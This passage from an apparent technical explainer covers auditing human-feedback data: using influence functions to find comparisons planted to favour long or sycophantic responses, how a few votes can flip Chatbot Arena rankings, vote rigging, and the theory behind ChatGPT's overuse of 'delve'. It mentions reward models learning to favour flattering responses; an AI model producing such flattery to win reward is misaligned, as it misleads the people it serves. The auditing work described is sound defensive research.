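Even if the average gap doesn't change, the site may have raised the scores of a few unusual responses, which a strongly optimised model would learn to produce. To check, the auditor can save a few dozen base-model responses to each test prompt, score them with both reward models, and count how often each reward model's highest-scoring response is flattering. This requires no further training. Teams that use DPO have to retrain the language model itself.

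### Estimating influence without retraining

During training, each comparison pushes the reward model's parameters in some direction. An influence function estimates where the parameters would have settled if one comparison had counted slightly more, and whether that would have raised or lowered the model's loss on a small set of trusted comparisons. The formula has three parts:

influence = −(slope of the trusted set's loss) × (curvature of the training loss)⁻¹ × (slope of the comparison's loss)

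The slopes show which way each set of data would move the parameters, and the curvature shows how strongly the rest of the training data limits that movement. A positive result means the comparison makes the model worse on the trusted set.

The near-tie can be worked out by hand. Suppose ten sites each supply 100 comparisons, one site always chooses B, and the model learns only one number, A's lead over B. Each vote for B lowers the lead by about 0.0019, and each vote for A raises it by about 0.0021. The faulty site's votes add up to −0.188, and each careful site's to +0.021. The estimated effect of removing the faulty site is therefore a rise of 0.188 in the lead. Actually removing it raises the lead by 0.208, so the estimate is about a tenth too small.

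In this example, an honest vote for B has the same influence as a faulty one. The auditor can identify the faulty site only by adding up the scores by site, which requires knowing where each comparison came from.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, made the method practical for a reward model with 8 billion parameters. They took 15,000 comparisons from the HH conversations and flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer responses. In a separate test, they flipped 4.17% to favour more sycophantic ones. The trusted set for the length test contained 2,629 comparisons in which the better response was concise, and the set for the sycophancy test contained 171 in which it was helpful without flattery.

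The measure of success was the chance that a randomly chosen planted label scores as more harmful than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing would give 50%. Influence functions reached 80% for length and 71% for sycophancy, while methods based on unusual data points or uncertain predictions reached about 60%.

At 71%, a threshold that flags 5% of ordinary labels would catch about 20% of the planted ones, if the scores for both kinds follow bell curves of equal spread. Only about one flagged label in seven would be planted, so influence scores are better for choosing which comparisons to recheck than for deciding which to delete.

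The researchers tried this on the original labels. People re-examined the 100 comparisons that looked most harmful on the concise set and another 100 chosen at random.

| Comparisons examined | Mislabelled | Correct | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with the most harmful scores | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 chosen at random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

The choice of trusted set matters more than its size. About 50 comparisons were enough, but the success rate fell to 62% when the researchers took the set from a different dataset. An auditor should therefore have experts label a few dozen comparisons from the pool under investigation, with a separate set for each suspected bias.

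For 100,000 comparisons, the calculation took 11.1 hours of preparation and then 92 seconds, compared with 28.8 hours for an earlier method. The preparation compresses each comparison's effect from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes, so the auditor can store the results and test further suspicions with little extra computation.

The study looked for biased comparisons rather than biased raters, and it measured their effects only on the reward model, without testing a language model trained against it. The researchers also warn that the approximation may become less accurate as models grow. If no comparison stands out, the auditor has learned only that no single one appears to matter much for this trusted set, since several faulty comparisons can have a large effect together even when each looks harmless.

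### When a few votes decide a ranking

Repeated runs don't show whether a result depends on a handful of comparisons, but studies of chatbot leaderboards have tested this. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models, and a Bradley-Terry model turns their votes into a ranking.

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change which model ranked first. They used influence scores to pick candidate votes, then deleted those votes and refitted the ranking model to confirm the result. On Chatbot Arena, deleting 2 of 57,477 votes made two versions of GPT-4 swap first and second place. In both votes, a visitor had preferred a much lower-ranked model to one of these GPT-4 versions.

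Random deletion had much less effect. When the researchers removed 1% of the votes at random, about 575, the leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. Even when models with overlapping confidence intervals could share first place, deleting 29 chosen votes changed which models were ranked first.

The ranking on MT-bench, a set of 80 designed questions judged mostly by graduate students, was much harder to change. Changing its leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. The researchers suggest that this was because of expert judges and careful questions, but MT-bench also compared only six models, which leaves fewer close rivals. Their follow-up supports the second explanation. After they removed every Chatbot Arena vote involving the second-placed model, changing the leader took 38 deletions instead of 2.

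Faulty votes can also change a ranking. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) replaced 10% of Chatbot Arena votes with random ones and followed three models that together appeared in under 10% of the votes. One rose five places, one fell five and one stayed where it was. Random votes favour no model, so these moves were probably due to chance among closely ranked models. Deliberate manipulation takes fewer votes. In simulations by Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, adding hundreds of votes to about 1.7 million improved a model's rank.

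Rankings of close competitors are fragile because they depend only on which score is higher. If one system wins 501 of 1,000 comparisons with another, deleting three of its wins puts the other ahead. A reward model's accuracy is an average over many pairs, most of which aren't close. If the model is right on 70% of 1,000 test comparisons, deleting any three of them changes its accuracy by at most about 0.2 percentage points.

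These studies didn't train language models on the votes, so they don't show that two votes could change a model's behaviour. But a reward model also has to rank near-ties, and best-of-N sampling uses only the ranking. With 1,000 careful labels, deleting 41 votes for the correction reverses the near-tie, and reversing the clear case takes 401 deletions. An auditor can run the same search on each sensitive subject and check whether the decisive comparisons come mostly from one site. The leaderboard version of this search took under three minutes on a personal computer for about 50,000 votes.

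### Did "delve" come from the raters' English?

ChatGPT became known for overusing words such as "delve" and "intricate". Willison (2024) reported that "delve" had become 10 to 100 times more common on the medical research site PubMed within a few years. He also summarised the Guardian journalist Alex Hern's theory that the cause was AI companies' use of raters in countries such as Nigeria. Hern, quoted on the blog Elezea, observes that "delve" is more common in Nigerian business English than in England or the US.

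The theory combines two claims: that human feedback raised the use of these words, and that it did so because of where the raters lived.

There is reasonable evidence that human feedback contributes to models' overuse of certain words. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) listed it among several possible causes, along with the choice of algorithm and various settings, and warned that working out how much each contributed was not straightforward. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) then imitated the feedback task and found that participants favoured text containing the overused words. According to the summary in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), neither the models' architecture nor their training data explains the overuse, and work on a Llama model links it more directly to human feedback.

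None of this is evidence about geography. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* leaves open whether the preference comes from who the raters are or from the task itself. People who skim unfamiliar text may treat certain words as a sign of quality, wherever they live. The fact that Nigerians use a word more often in business doesn't show that Nigerian raters reward it more often in a chatbot's answers. The passage from Hern's article is about workers who supplied example text, and a model can pick up a word from examples without anyone preferring it in a comparison.

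The size of the rise doesn't help to identify a country either. By the formula above, at β = 10, a response containing "delve" becomes ten times more likely relative to the same response without it if 56% of raters prefer it. A slight preference among raters everywhere could therefore cause the rise.

The tests in this section could show whether the raters' location or the task itself causes the model to overuse these words. Raters in several countries would judge the same pairs of texts, which differ only in these words, under the same instructions. The company would then retrain the model repeatedly, leaving out one country's comparisons each time. Leaving out the Nigerian raters should make the words rarer if location is the cause, but should make little difference if the task is. In the second case, a company that had stopped hiring in Nigeria to fix the overuse would have dismissed its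 raters needlessly.

### The records an auditor needs

The retraining test for "delve" requires knowing who supplied each comparison, so an outsider can't run it, and a company can run it only if it recorded that information.

| Record | What the auditor can't do without it |
|---|---|
| Site, including any subcontractor | Retrain without the site, or add up influence by site |
| A lasting code for each rater | Resample raters, or see that a few people supplied the decisive comparisons |
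| The rule that assigned each comparison | Tell a site's bias from an unusual mix of subjects |
| Version and date of the instructions | Tell a change in raters from a change in what the buyer asked for |
| Group weights, filters and relabelling | Rebuild the pool that the model actually learned from |
| Versions of the models that wrote and graded the responses | Remove verdicts that depend on a faulty site |
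| Seeds, β and the saved base model | Repeat the training run |

The rules for choosing which models visitors compare are easy to overlook. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that Chatbot Arena chooses which two models a visitor sees and changes how often it picks each model as others are added or removed. The votes may therefore shift because the pairs have changed. According to Zhao and colleagues, the site favours new models and pairs whose relative ranking is uncertain, but doesn't publish the exact rule.

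Public datasets usually lack several of these records. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report that rater identifiers are not reliably available and that detailed logs of who received which task are often missing. In the Chatbot Arena data that Huang, Shen and colleagues used, each record gives the two models, their answers to a prompt and the visitor's choice. The researchers could identify the two votes that decided first place, but they could not tell from those fields whether the same person cast both.

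If a public dataset has no site labels, a researcher can still plant errors in it but has to invent the sites. The researcher can't retrain the model with a real site's data left out, or add up the influence of each site's comparisons. Grouping comparisons by the opinions they express doesn't replace the label, because it would put honest raters from many sites in the same group as a faulty site whose comparisons happened to match theirs. Publishers could release random codes for sites and raters without naming anyone, but they would first have to check that a rater's prompts and pattern of choices don't reveal who the rater is.
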